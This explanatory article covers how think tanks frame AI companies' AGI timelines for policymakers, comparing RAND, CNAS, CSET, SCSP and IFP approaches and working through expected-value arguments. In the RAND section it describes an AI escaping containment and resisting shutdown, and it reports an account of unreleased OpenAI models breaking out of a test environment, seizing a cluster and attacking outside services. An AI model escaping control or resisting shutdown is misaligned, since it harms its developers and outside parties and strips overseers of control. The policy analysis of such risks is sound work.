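# How think tanks carry AI companies' AGI timelines to government officials

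## What do think tanks do with company forecasts of AGI?

Think tanks study public policy and publish advice for the people who make it. Some now spend much of their time on the AI industry's prediction that machines will match or exceed human experts within a few years. Many officials first encounter this prediction in a think tank's report, testimony or crisis exercise, and by then the think tank has usually changed it. The think tank may present it as a date to prepare for, a hypothetical, one possibility in a range, or an example of sales talk. Each version leads to different advice, even when the underlying forecast is the same.

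### AGI, superintelligence and timelines

The prediction usually concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at human level or above across a wide range of cognitive tasks. Researchers and companies agree on little beyond that. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank in Washington, defines AGI loosely as systems that reach human levels of performance on a wide variety of tasks. In May 2025, Helen Toner of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) described AGI to a House subcommittee as AI that is as capable as human experts across a wide range of fields. Her definition is much stricter, because most people are not experts in most fields.

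Superintelligence, the stage after AGI, is AI far more capable than humans in most domains. According to Mediafax's *De la inteligența artificială generală la „superinteligență”*, Google DeepMind researchers use the term for a system that could consistently outperform whole teams of specialists in almost every field. Since September 2026, the Trump administration has used "super intelligence" as its official name for AI in general, so an American document containing the phrase may not be about AI that surpasses humans.

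A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some stated level, and a short timeline is one of about five years or less. The date depends heavily on the level, so people looking at the same AI systems can give very different dates. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, judges AGI by generality, and thinks language models became general once they could do things nobody had trained them to do. On those grounds, he and Peter Norvig of Stanford announced in a 2023 essay that AGI had arrived. Joscha Bach, one of the researchers who took up the term before companies did, wants a system that learns better than people do from far less reading. By his standard AGI has not arrived, and it is not obvious that training on more text brings it closer. Musser reported both views in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* in September 2026.

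### What the companies have claimed

In March 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, sent the White House a forecast in response to a public request for ideas on a national AI plan. It avoided the term AGI and wrote of "powerful AI", meaning systems that match or exceed Nobel Prize winners across most disciplines, work on their own for days or weeks, use any software a person can use and operate laboratory equipment through digital connections. Anthropic (2025) wrote that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". The company was firmer in its public post about the submission, writing that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". The difference matters to anyone who repeats the claim, because the forecast in the post could prove wrong by the middle of 2027, while "could" and "as soon as" are compatible with almost any outcome.

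The window for this forecast has only just opened as of early December 2026, and on the public evidence no system has met its description yet. In November 2026, One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* tested Anthropic's newest model against an easier standard, which is matching most human experts at most intellectual tasks that a person can do on a computer. It concluded that the model "almost" met that standard, because it still fell well behind people in important parts of many tasks. A system that fails the easier standard also fails Anthropic's. But Anthropic has unreleased models too, so testing its public ones can't show whether any of its systems meets the description.

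The chief executives of OpenAI and Google DeepMind made their own forecasts, which Toner quoted to Congress. Sam Altman of OpenAI thought AGI would "probably get developed during this president's term", which ends in January 2029. Demis Hassabis, who then led Google DeepMind, put it three to five years away, or roughly 2028 to 2030. *Demis Hassabis prévoit l’arrivée de l’AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026) reports that he shortened this to 2028 or perhaps 2029 in a magazine interview in October 2026. Koray Kavukcuoglu had succeeded him as head of the laboratory in August. *Google DeepMind chief says AI models are now helping build better AI* (Mathur, 2026) reports that Kavukcuoglu told the Financial Times AGI remained the laboratory's guiding ambition.

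Some of Altman's peers say that his forecast has already come true. When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, closed the press briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". He also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when a reporter asked whether this was a formal declaration, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took these remarks as proof that AGI had become a marketing term. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or named a test. Test results do not settle whether AGI has arrived either. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the test organisers' standard software and 99.9 per cent with an adapter that preserves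 the model's reasoning between steps.

OpenAI's best-known date is a goal rather than a forecast. In the autumn of 2025 its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented a roadmap that aimed for an AI "research intern" by September 2026 and, by March 2028, what The Decoder described as a fully autonomous AI researcher that can run independent projects. The roadmap is about automated AI research, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI and might thereby speed up everything else. This is different from AGI, though people often treat one as a sign of the other. When a company sets a goal, it announces what it will try to do, and it may have commercial reasons to aim high. Missing the goal would show that the work was harder than planned, but it wouldn't refute anyone's prediction.

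OpenAI says it has taken the first step. *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 6 September, reports that "according to our measurements" the company now has a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But the post also says that, over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. The target for the second step is still March 2028, and OpenAI reports "strong progress" so far. The wording of that target has shifted slightly, from a fully autonomous researcher in The Decoder's account of the roadmap to one that works under human supervision in OpenAI's post. An adviser who passes on only the date will leave out that difference.

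### Who can check the claims

Officials have few ways to test any of this themselves, because the companies hold most of the evidence. The best outside assessment so far came in November 2026 from METR, a Berkeley nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. Its researchers spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data and interviewed staff. They estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to AI itself. Humans still controlled the process, as The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* noted.

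That finding somewhat supports short timelines, but faster progress on benchmarks does not establish when AGI will arrive. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) also discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, conceded in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* that outside observers and policymakers struggle to get a strong sense of how fast progress is accelerating.

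A think tank generally sees less than METR did, so it has little chance of producing a better date than the companies. It mostly contributes framing, by choosing how to define the problem, and that choice suggests who should act and how.

### Think tanks and their routes to officials

Several other kinds of organisation also advise governments on AI. A lobby group argues for its members or clients. A company policy team speaks for its employer, as Anthropic's did in March 2025. A government research service, such as the Congressional Research Service in Washington, works for the legislature and sets out options without recommending one. A think tank chooses many of its own questions, recommends what it likes and claims to be independent of the interests at stake. (Whether its funders affect the answers is a separate dispute.)

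RAND, a nonprofit that grew out of a US Air Force project in the 1940s, does much of its research under contract to government departments and now has a centre devoted to the geopolitics of AGI. CSET, which Georgetown University set up in 2019, concentrates on security and emerging technology, with a strong interest in China. CNAS, founded in 2007, works more broadly on defence and foreign policy. When the White House asked for comments on its AI plan in early 2025, CSET and CNAS responded, as did OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to Just Security. Companies can therefore reach officials without think tanks. After the plan came out that July, Anthropic said that many of the plan's recommendations reflected the company's own submission. The claim is plausible, though Anthropic has an interest in making it.

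Think tanks have ways to reach officials that companies lack, or that carry more weight when the speaker has nothing to sell. Published reports are the most visible, and they reach more people when journalists cover them, as Axios did in January 2026 with a CSET workshop report on automated AI research. Testimony puts a think tank's wording into the official record, and Toner, who now runs CSET, has testified before several congressional committees since 2019. Private briefings let officials ask questions they would not ask in public, but these briefings leave almost no record, so their effect is hard to study.

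In a tabletop exercise, players take the roles of officials and respond to an invented crisis while a facilitator runs the discussion. RAND's *Center for the Geopolitics of AGI* describes hundreds of these "Day After" simulations, for policymakers, industry leaders, academics and international partners. Unlike readers of a report that assumes AGI, players have to act as though the assumption were true for as long as the game lasts.

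People also carry ideas with them when they change jobs. Jason Matheny, CSET's founding director, left for technology posts in the Biden White House in 2021 and became president of RAND in 2022. Toner advised policymakers and grantmakers at the foundation Open Philanthropy before she joined CSET, and sat on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023. Careers like these give think tanks expertise that would be hard to get otherwise. They also mean that advisers, officials and company directors may have learned to think about AGI in the same organizations.

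### One claim, four treatments

An official who asks what to do about the claim "AGI by 2027" is already working from a simplification. Anthropic wrote of "powerful AI", and its definition is more demanding than most definitions of AGI. Even careful people lose such differences, as Toner did when she told Congress that the companies' chief executives expected AGI within two to five years. She supported this with Altman's and Hassabis's remarks about AGI and a quotation from Anthropic's Dario Amodei about AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things". Her single range combined the forecasts of three men who had different ideas of the goal.

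An adviser who accepts the claim uses 2027 as a planning assumption, which planners treat as true whether or not they believe it, and works backwards from that deadline. Anthropic's submission is an example of this reasoning, though it comes from a company. Anthropic projected that training a single leading model would need about five gigawatts of power by 2027, so it asked for 50 gigawatts of new capacity for the AI industry by that year, along with faster security clearances and classified channels between laboratories and intelligence agencies. Advisers tend to leave out measures that take longer than the deadline allows, such as a treaty or a new generation of civil servants with technical training. If AGI then takes until 2040, the government will have spent heavily in a hurry and neglected slower measures that it had time for.

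In conditional planning, a think tank works out what to do if AGI arrives, without estimating when it will. CNAS makes no judgment on whether or when AGI will arrive, but its report assumes a world in which AGI exists or is imminent. The report follows US-China competition through four phases, from a race that neither side has won to a world in which both have the technology. Much of the resulting advice depends on events. For example, CNAS recommends that the United States prepare to reverse-engineer or steal AGI if China gets it first. RAND's list of five national security problems that AGI would pose does not depend on a date either. Officials can use this work without taking a position on forecasts of AGI by 2027. But a budget office needs to know how likely AGI is before it can decide how much to spend on preparing for it, and conditional planning doesn't provide that estimate.

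Uncertainty-first advisers leave open how likely an early arrival of AGI is. They treat 2027 as the early end of a range that may run for decades, and they look for steps that make sense across it. Toner's testimony leans this way after relaying the forecasts. She allowed that the companies' timelines might be too optimistic but argued that the stakes would be enormous anyway. She concluded that the government should protect the trade secrets of leading AI companies and should understand and monitor what they are building. Both steps would be useful whether AGI arrived in 2027 or 2040. The CNAS report makes a similar recommendation, that Washington track the inputs to AGI and key performance thresholds, so one document can treat the forecasts in two ways. The weakness of this approach is that steps nobody will regret are often modest, and they may not do enough in time if the early date turns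 out to be right.

A sceptic can dismiss the forecasts as hype, pointing to Brockman's "spiritual concept" and asking why a government should organise itself around a word that its main users decline to define and that helps them raise money. The sceptic would advise the government to deal with the AI systems already in use, demand proof of performance before buying them, and not set up a separate AGI programme. This would save a good deal of money and attention if the forecasts are wrong, but if they are right, the government would reach 2027 with no staff who can test the systems and no plan for a rival that has them. The sceptic also has a stronger case against the word than against the trend, because METR's measurements of faster progress do not depend on anyone's definition of AGI.

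The end of 2027 may not show which adviser was right. Prominent people already disagree about whether AGI arrived in 2023, arrived in September 2026 or remains some way off, and another year of better models could leave their views unchanged. This is a problem for anyone who accepted or rejected the date, and also for conditional planning, because a plan that begins "if AGI arrives" requires someone to recognize that it has. CNAS concedes that AGI's emergence may be neither discrete nor observable, in which case the four phases CNAS describes would have no clear boundaries.

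## Why do some think tanks plan for AGI without knowing when it will come?

Most think tanks that urge governments to prepare for AGI decline to predict when it will arrive. They argue that AGI is plausible, that its effects on national security would be enormous, and that officials who wait until it arrives to start thinking about it will be too late. A smaller number openly accept the AI companies' short timelines. This difference matters less than it seems to, because the advice of think tanks that give a date often doesn't depend on it, and the others usually rely on an unstated estimate of how likely AGI is and how soon it could come.

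### Think tanks that accept a short timeline

In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank that works on technological rivalry with China, addressed a memo to Donald Trump's transition team. According to SCSP's *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)* (2025), "the next level of AGI is expected to be here this year". A footnote supports the claim with two opinions, one from a blog post by Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI and has an interest in the answer, and the other from a magazine article by Ylli Bajraktari, SCSP's own chief executive.

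The phrase "next level" refers to a scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues that divides AGI into levels of performance. SCSP noted that "virtuoso" AGI did not exist yet, but did not name the level it expected in 2025. A reader checking the memo a year later could not have told whether the forecast had come true.

SCSP wanted the government to run several "moonshot" programmes at once, modelled on the Manhattan Project. It proposed an AGI computing cluster on a military base near Washington, led by a general, and a six-month steering committee that would report to the president. It also asked for plans to destroy, disrupt or delay any AGI system that a rival had turned into a weapon against the United States. The memo's date for AGI adds urgency, but very little of the plan depends on what happened in 2025. The proposed infrastructure bank, for example, would invest over long periods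 and would be about as useful if AGI took ten years. SCSP's argument rests mostly on competition with China, which it believed trailed in model performance but was better organised to pursue AGI and had far more electricity (about 8,950 terawatt-hours generated in 2022, against 4,439 in the United States).

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) is harder to classify. In March 2025 it answered the same White House request for comments as Anthropic, but its *Response to OSTP RFI on AI Action Plan* (2025) contains no date for AGI. IAPS wrote that AI could eventually exceed human capabilities in many areas that matter for defence, conceded that experts differ on when, and expected major breakthroughs to continue during the Trump administration. That July, it described AI as accelerating towards "very powerful artificial general intelligence", but again gave no date. More recently it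 advised the executive branch on what to do in the next six months about sudden jumps in capability, so it probably thinks time is short, even if it has not published a forecast. Still, much of what it asked for in 2025, such as security standards for the files that hold a trained model and more government capacity to test AI systems, would be worth having even if AGI were decades away.

The AI Futures Project, a group that writes detailed scenarios of AI development, states its time horizon more openly. Its *Early US policy priorities for AGI* defines "early" as within the next two or three years. The group tests each policy by tracing its effects through a scenario, and it found that some proposals that look good at first fail this test.

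### RAND's five hard problems

In February 2025 Jim Mitre, who directs RAND's work on global and emerging risks, and Joel Predd, a senior engineer, published a paper on the security problems that AGI would create. According to RAND, they did not try to guess whether AGI would come in a few years, in a few decades or never. Mitre repeated the argument in written testimony to a Senate subcommittee the following month. In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, Mitre (2025) asked what the government would do if an AI company announced a model that could do the work of a million elite programmers at the touch of a button, and then described five distinct problems.

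An AI system might become a "wonder weapon", so good at finding and exploiting flaws in computer defences that its owner could attack an enemy's networks and disable the enemy's means of hitting back. Fear of retaliation normally deters such an attack, so a country that could prevent retaliation would gain a large advantage by attacking first and have a reason to do so. RAND's *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* (2025) also describes how a country without the weapon might be tempted to strike a rival that is about to get one.

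AGI might also cause systemic shifts, gradually changing the balance of power by altering many parts of warfare at once. It could favour forces that search over forces that hide, or large numbers of weapons over precise ones, or change how much a commander should control from headquarters. Mitre draws on Michael Horowitz's history of military innovation to argue that adopting a technology has mattered more than inventing it, so the country that builds AGI first may not gain the most from it. This fits awkwardly with the idea of a wonder weapon, because a government that fears a decisive weapon will put its money into getting AGI first, while one that expects a gradual shift will spend more on training and reorganising its forces.

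AGI could help nonexperts make dangerous weapons, such as virulent malware, by acting as what Mitre calls a "malicious mentor" that explains each step and puts it in context. Mitre concedes that knowing how to build a weapon of mass destruction is different from building one, but he expects the practical barriers to fall too, partly because AI agents can carry out some of the tasks.

AGI might have enough autonomy to count as an actor in its own right. Mitre imagines a system with advanced programming skills that escapes the computers meant to contain it and operates across the internet in ways its designers did not intend. Such a system may resist being switched off because that would stop it from pursuing its objective. This was hypothetical when Mitre wrote it. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, unreleased OpenAI models broke out of an internal test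 environment in July 2026, took over one of the company's computing clusters and attacked outside services, including the AI platform Hugging Face. IAPS called it the first known case of an AI system choosing a target and carrying out a whole attack against its developer's intentions. The incident shows that part of this problem can appear before anyone agrees that AGI exists, though it doesn't show that AI systems will resist being switched off.

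The race to build AGI could itself cause a conflict. If one government believes that a rival is close to a decisive advantage, it may build up its forces or attack early, even if the rival is nowhere near one. Mitre compares this to the miscalculations that people feared during the Cold War. The risk exists even if AGI is impossible, as long as enough powerful people think it is possible.

Mitre and Predd's main rule is that a strategy should consider all five problems and not "over-optimize for any one". In the RAND interview, Mitre applied this to two popular proposals. A Manhattan Project for AGI makes sense if the goal is to keep the United States ahead, but it might provoke China into racing and increase instability. A moratorium on development until the technology is controllable would deal with the danger of a rogue AI, but it could let China or another country pull ahead and perhaps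 turn AGI into a weapon.

The rule is good for spotting plans that focus on a single problem, and Mitre offered the five problems to the Senate as a way to check the next National Defense Strategy. It is less useful for choosing between plans that pass the check. For example, officials might have to decide whether to give military hackers immediate access to the newest models. Wide access would help the armed forces adapt to a systemic shift, but it would also create more opportunities for theft and misuse. Under the rule, officials would consider both effects, but to decide which matters more, they need some idea of how likely each problem is.

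In *Artificial General Intelligence's Five Hard National Security Problems*, a video version of his testimony, Mitre (2025) gives modest advice on what to do now. He asks the government to understand the current technology, let its staff experiment with it on suitable computers and networks, and write plans for contingencies such as a loss of control or a surprise Chinese lead. Most of this would be fairly cheap, and much of it could start within months.

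### Assuming the worst

Predd took the argument further in July 2025 in *America Should Assume the Worst About AI*, an essay with Matan Chorev for the website of *Foreign Affairs* (Chorev and Predd, 2025). The essay begins with three events that upset the plans of American presidents: the attacks of September 2001, the Arab revolutions and Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Chorev and Predd argue that policymakers could foresee many of the forces behind these events but mostly failed to plan for the hardest forms the events might take. They expect AI to be more disruptive still, and advise leaders, whether optimistic or pessimistic about the technology, to be ready to change their strategies.

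The examples show that neglecting a foreseeable danger can be expensive. They are weaker evidence that governments should prepare for AGI in particular, because all three crises happened. A fair test would also count the crises that experts foresaw but that never came, and the money governments spent preparing for them. Chorev and Predd write that some ideas that look unnecessary today will seem obvious in hindsight, which is surely true but doesn't help an official work out which ones.

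Chorev and Predd say in their essay that nobody can know the exact path AI will take. But they want leaders to be ready for events the government could have to deal with this decade, and perhaps during this presidential term, which is also the limit of Altman's forecast. They present these dates as possibilities and do not endorse any company's prediction. Still, a reader who thought nothing serious could happen before 2045 would have no reason to share their urgency.

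The title's call to assume the worst goes further than the argument. It means planning as if a bad outcome were certain, but RAND lists five bad outcomes whose remedies conflict. For example, a government that assumed the worst about wonder weapons would race, which is what it would avoid doing if it assumed the worst about instability. In *On the Geopolitics of AGI*, Mitre and Predd say more narrowly that RAND accepts AI that matches or exceeds human capabilities as "a technically credible possibility". They think that not accepting this would risk leaving the country "intellectually bankrupt" if and when AGI arrives. This position is easier to defend because it only requires the government to think ahead.

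### A world that already has AGI

*Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes's report for CNAS, rests on a stronger assumption than RAND's, which is only that AGI is possible. It stipulates that AGI is imminent or already here. This lets Stokes skip the argument over timelines and spend the report on geopolitics.

Stokes rejects the idea that whoever builds AGI will automatically dominate the world. To gain wealth or influence from AGI, a state would have to use it for specific valuable tasks, and do them more cheaply than it could by other means. He warns that states may sometimes fail to do this. Mitre makes a similar point about adoption. Both points are useful corrections to company forecasts, which cover what a system will be able to do but include much less about what a government could do with it.

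He proposes five mechanisms by which AGI could shift power between Washington and Beijing:

- AGI could raise economic growth and productive capacity, giving a state more resources for everything else.
- A state could use it to consolidate its influence over the global information environment.
- It could provide new military capabilities.
- AGI systems could act against their makers' intentions or escape control on a large scale, so that a country might lose power through its own technology.
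- The changes could have political effects further downstream. One of Stokes's recommendations is to cushion AGI's effects on society, so that cohesion does not deteriorate at home or abroad.

The list overlaps with RAND's but differs in emphasis. Mitre is mostly concerned with dangers to the United States, and he treats the race as a separate danger. Stokes explains how either country might gain or lose, so economic growth comes first on his list. He also discusses each mechanism's limits, to correct a debate that he thinks often becomes fantastical.

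In the first of the report's four phases, both countries are pursuing AGI. In the second, one is close to achieving it, and the other has to decide whether to interfere while it still can. CNAS recommends that the United States hold a scenario exercise to test when and how it might intervene to stop China. In the third phase, only one country has AGI, and the recommendation to steal or reverse-engineer Chinese technology would apply. In the fourth, both have it. The sequence shows officials that a sensible policy in one phase may be reckless in another. For example, attacking a rival's laboratory would achieve much less once the rival had AGI.

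The report returns to timing in two places. Stokes makes a very loose forecast that the push toward AGI will shape the rivalry over the coming "years and decades", assuming progress continues at its present pace or accelerates. CNAS also tells policymakers to balance near-term and long-term bets on AI. They can't do that without a view on how long AGI will take, because the right mix for an arrival in 2028 differs from the right mix for 2045.

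### How likely does AGI have to be?

RAND and CNAS, like many others who write about advanced AI, argue that governments should prepare for AGI now because it may come and the consequences would be very large. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), for example, acknowledges much uncertainty about whether automated AI research would compress years of progress into months, but concludes that the stakes justify urgent steps. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) sees "a serious chance" of AI far smarter than humans within a decade. Mitre says "plausible". A reader could reasonably take these phrases to mean anything from 5 to 50 per cent.

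For example, suppose that preparing for AGI costs 1 unit, and that AGI would inflict a loss of 30 units on a country that had not prepared and no loss on one that had. If the probability of AGI is *p*, preparation saves 30 × *p* units on average, so it is worth the cost when *p* is above one in thirty, or about 3.3 per cent.

Many people in national security would say that the real probability of AGI is far above one in thirty. In *Safety Takes a Back Seat*, a survey of practitioners by the Institute for Security and Technology, the median respondent's best guess was that AGI would arrive by 2032, and they were 90 per cent confident that it would arrive by 2040. The survey is good evidence of what these people believe but poor evidence of when AGI will arrive, and some of them may have formed their views by reading think tanks' work. A CNAS commentary in The Dispatch (2025) warned that nobody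 knows whether AGI is possible, but someone who takes that literally can still put the probability above one in thirty.

The result depends heavily on the figure of 30, which is invented. If preparation averted only a tenth of the loss, it would save 3 × *p* and the threshold would rise to about 33 per cent, high enough that reasonable people could disagree about whether *p* exceeds it. If the loss were 3,000 and preparation averted all of it, the threshold would fall to about 0.03 per cent. By that reasoning, governments should prepare for almost any catastrophe someone could describe, which they can't do. Mitre lists synthetic biology and China as other large risks. Preparing for these would draw on the same money and staff as preparing for AGI, so officials have to compare probabilities even when all the dangers are plausible.

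The date matters as much as the probability. If the preparations take three years and AGI comes in two, they avert nothing and the government has lost its money. The calculation should therefore use the probability that AGI arrives after the preparations are complete. Suppose an official gives a 90 per cent chance to AGI arriving within two years, 2 per cent to its arriving after year three, and 8 per cent to its never arriving. The official thinks AGI is 92 per cent likely but should still reject the three-year programme, because its expected benefit is 30 × 0.02, or 0.6, which is less than its cost of 1. People with very short timelines should prefer crude measures that are quick to put in place.

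Long timelines create a different problem, because a government with time can wait and learn more. Suppose that waiting a year would save half a unit because officials would have a better idea of what to buy. Starting now instead of next year then makes a difference only if AGI arrives during the fourth year, when the early programme would be ready but the late one would not. Starting now is worthwhile if the chance of AGI arriving that year is above 0.5 divided by 30, or about 1.7 per cent. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some work can also wait because superintelligent AI, if it shared human aims, could solve some of the problems itself, but that many others will go badly unless people prepare in advance.

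Progress might also stall. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review that gives no definitive date, warns that the conditions for another AI "winter" remain plausible. It lists a technical plateau, a shortage of computing power, tighter credit, a public backlash and regulation as possible causes. In a long stagnation, questions about AGI timelines would become less pressing, and American strategy would focus on research and innovation more broadly. A government that had built institutions solely for AGI would have to find another use for them.

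A conditional planner can therefore write a report without giving a date for AGI, but still has to consider timing when deciding what to fund. To recommend a programme, the planner has to believe that AGI is likely enough to justify the cost and will probably not arrive before the programme is ready. A very rough estimate is enough for Mitre's three steps, because understanding current models and writing contingency plans are inexpensive and quick. They would also help with AI systems that fall well short of AGI. A moonshot costs much more and takes longer, so recommending one requires a much better estimate.

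IFP's August 2026 report on automated AI research says that OpenAI and Anthropic leaders expect full automation by 2028, while a simple METR model predicts that over 99 per cent of AI research tasks will be automated in 2032. IFP doesn't choose between these forecasts. It recommends an "if-then" approach, in which the government sets thresholds for dangerous automation in advance and tries to shift resources away from the riskiest work if a company crosses one. In the meantime, it prefers measures that would bring benefits even if the risks proved unlikely, such as a budget of at least $84 million a year for the federal centre that evaluates AI models. The date matters less under this approach because some of the measures would be useful even without AGI, but IFP still has to judge how much to spend on those that wouldn't.

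### Could preparing for a race start one?

Critics argue that preparation can do harm beyond its cost, which the calculation so far leaves out. According to the World Peace Foundation's *Is Superintelligent AI Already Waging World War X?*, America is building AI without guardrails because it believes China is developing a hostile AI. The essay compares this to the British-German naval rivalry before the First World War and the nuclear arms race, in which each side's fear of the other kept the cycle going. On this view, a think tank that tells Washington to prepare for a race with China helps cause that race.

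The example can include this objection. If preparing carries a 5 per cent chance of provoking a crisis that costs 30 units, its expected cost rises from 1 unit to 2.5, and the probability of AGI above which preparing is worthwhile rises from 3.3 per cent to about 8.3 per cent. Someone who thinks AGI is fairly likely would still prepare. If the chance of provoking a crisis were 50 per cent, the expected cost would be 16 units, and preparing would be worthwhile only if AGI were more likely than not.

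That chance depends partly on what China is already doing. SCSP pointed to two Beijing research institutes that openly aim to build AGI, and to Xi Jinping's statements about leading the world in AI by 2030, as signs that China was well organised for the contest. Stokes thinks AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities, but that Chinese developers do not yet treat it as their guiding goal, as Silicon Valley does, and perhaps never will. If he is right, a highly public American crash programme could persuade Beijing to commit firmly to AGI. American restraint would do less to prevent a race if one is already under way, as SCSP believes.

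The RAND researchers accept much of the objection. Instability is one of their five problems, and Mitre cites the danger of provoking China as a reason for caution about a new Manhattan Project. They reply that ignoring AGI would also be dangerous and that preparation can include cooperation. *Incentives for U.S.-China Conflict, Competition, and Cooperation* finds some incentive to cooperate on each of the five problems. The incentive is clearest on the problems of nonexperts with dangerous weapons and AI systems that act on their own, because neither government could handle these alone. In November 2024, the two countries' leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should decide on the use of nuclear weapons, and the paper treats this agreement as a foundation for further talks. But it also says that mutual limits on advanced military AI would be extremely difficult to agree on and that cooperation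 will not happen without deliberate diplomacy.

CNAS gives a similar reply. Stokes thinks rivalry and the need for coordination will constantly conflict, and that policymakers have to manage the tension because they can't resolve it. He recommends diplomatic channels with China that cover AGI, and he believes their prospects have improved since American and Chinese leaders discussed AI in Beijing in May 2026. But he also recommends preparing to steal Chinese AGI and rehearsing ways to stop China from building it, so a Chinese official who read all his recommendations might reasonably doubt the offer to talk.

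The reply is convincing for some kinds of preparation. China has little to fear from American officials who understand current models, plan for an AI that escapes control, or keep a line open to Beijing for emergencies. It has more to fear from a military AGI cluster or plans to sabotage Chinese laboratories, and promises of dialogue would not remove that fear. The companies compete with one another whatever think tanks write, so a cautious paper from RAND probably adds little to the race, though a presidential crash programme of the kind SCSP proposed would add much more.

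Specialists have not settled how much weight the danger of racing deserves. In 2025 RAND and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned papers on the race to AGI from experts in AI and international relations. Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers whether the greatest risks come from the ambiguous period before AGI or from the speed and rivalry of the race. Governments should spend first on finding out what their rivals have if the ambiguous period is more dangerous, but if the race is, they should be wary of any programme that looks like an attempt to win it.

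## How do researchers turn uncertainty about AI progress into advice?

Conditional planners leave out the date of AGI, but they still need a rough idea of it to decide what to fund. Uncertainty-first researchers start with the dates. They set out the range of plausible futures, look for evidence that would distinguish between them, and recommend steps that would be useful in most of them. For steps that are too expensive or disruptive to take on a guess, they can choose a trigger, an observable event that would start the step. Think tanks have done much more work on the range and the evidence than on triggers, which exposes them to the criticism that they give officials a reason to wait.

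### The range of dates

Toner's *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*, published in April 2025, describes how much forecasts had shortened in a few years. Before ChatGPT, people with short timelines thought there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within 10 or 20 years. They wanted to start immediately on safety research, laboratory security and international agreement, because these might take decades. People with long timelines saw no evidence that AI would get very advanced in the next 30 years, and preferred to work on bias, surveillance and poor labour conditions. In 2016 one writer wrote 8,500 words to defend the claim that advanced AI had a better than 10 per cent chance of arriving by 2036. By 2025, many people known for long timelines were predicting human-level AI in 10 or 20 years.

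If some preparations take that long, even a government that trusts only the sceptics has reason to begin them. But forecasters read one another and follow the same news, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. A reader commenting on *First post of @Helen Toner (of OpenAI board crisis fame)'s new Substack*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that timelines had shortened only "within people the author knows about in tech circles". The reader described a room of computational physicists who laughed when someone asked whether AI could soon replace them. This is one anecdote, and the physicists may know little about recent AI, but they know how hard their own jobs are, so an adviser should allow a substantial chance that AGI will arrive much later.

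In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that nearly everyone should treat a wide range of dates as plausible. His best example is Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, who is known for short timelines. Kokotajlo forecasts when AI will be at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. His single most likely year is 2028, but he gives only a 27 per cent chance that it will have happened by then. His median is 2030, and his 80 per cent interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own forecast is for AI that would double the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if its aims were bad. His median is 2038, with an 80 per cent interval from 3 to 100 years.

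Even ranges this wide rule out some plans. Ord calculates that Kokotajlo's forecast implies a 28 per cent chance of arrival in the current presidential term, 35 per cent in the next, 13 per cent in the one after that and 24 per cent later still. A government that planned only for the most likely term would be wrong about two times in three. Early arrival is likely enough to justify quick precautions, and the 37 per cent chance of arrival after the next term also justifies projects that take a decade.

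### Jagged progress

A single date also implies that AI will reach human level at most tasks at about the same time. Toner argued in an October 2025 talk, *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, that AI may remain "jagged", meaning very good at some tasks and poor at others that people find about equally hard. The best models of 2024 got about half of a set of PhD-level questions right, but they struggled to determine whether the lines in a picture crossed once or twice.

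She gave several reasons to expect this to last. Developers can train a model intensively where a computer can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding, but nobody has a quick way to check a business strategy. It also helps if the user can paste everything relevant into the model, as a programmer can with code. A colleague of Toner's who manages CSET's finances can't do this, because she works across awkward university websites and outdated guidance, and has to know whom to ask for an exception. AI is easier to use among cooperative scientists than in a war, where an enemy will try to trick it. Some work is also physical, or benefits from years of hands-on experience.

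Toner still expects AI to improve, and thinks it could be very disruptive in the short run and exceed humans at most or all things in the long run. She advises paying more attention to the order in which capabilities arrive. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET*, she said that if AI stays jagged, meaning much better at some tasks than others, automated researchers would be less likely to make ten years of progress in six months. Governments would then have more time to experiment and adapt. She was not certain of this and wanted researchers to keep studying rapid and uniform progress too.

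Particular examples of jaggedness date quickly, but the general pattern was still there a year later, when a November 2026 test of Anthropic's newest model found it well behind people in important parts of many tasks. It is less certain that jaggedness will slow progress. AI research consists largely of writing code and running experiments on computers. The setting is cooperative and the results are often easy to measure, so by Toner's own criteria it should be among the easier kinds of work to automate. AI could therefore speed up its own development even if it stayed bad at other work, such as university accounting.

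### Why experts disagree about automated AI research

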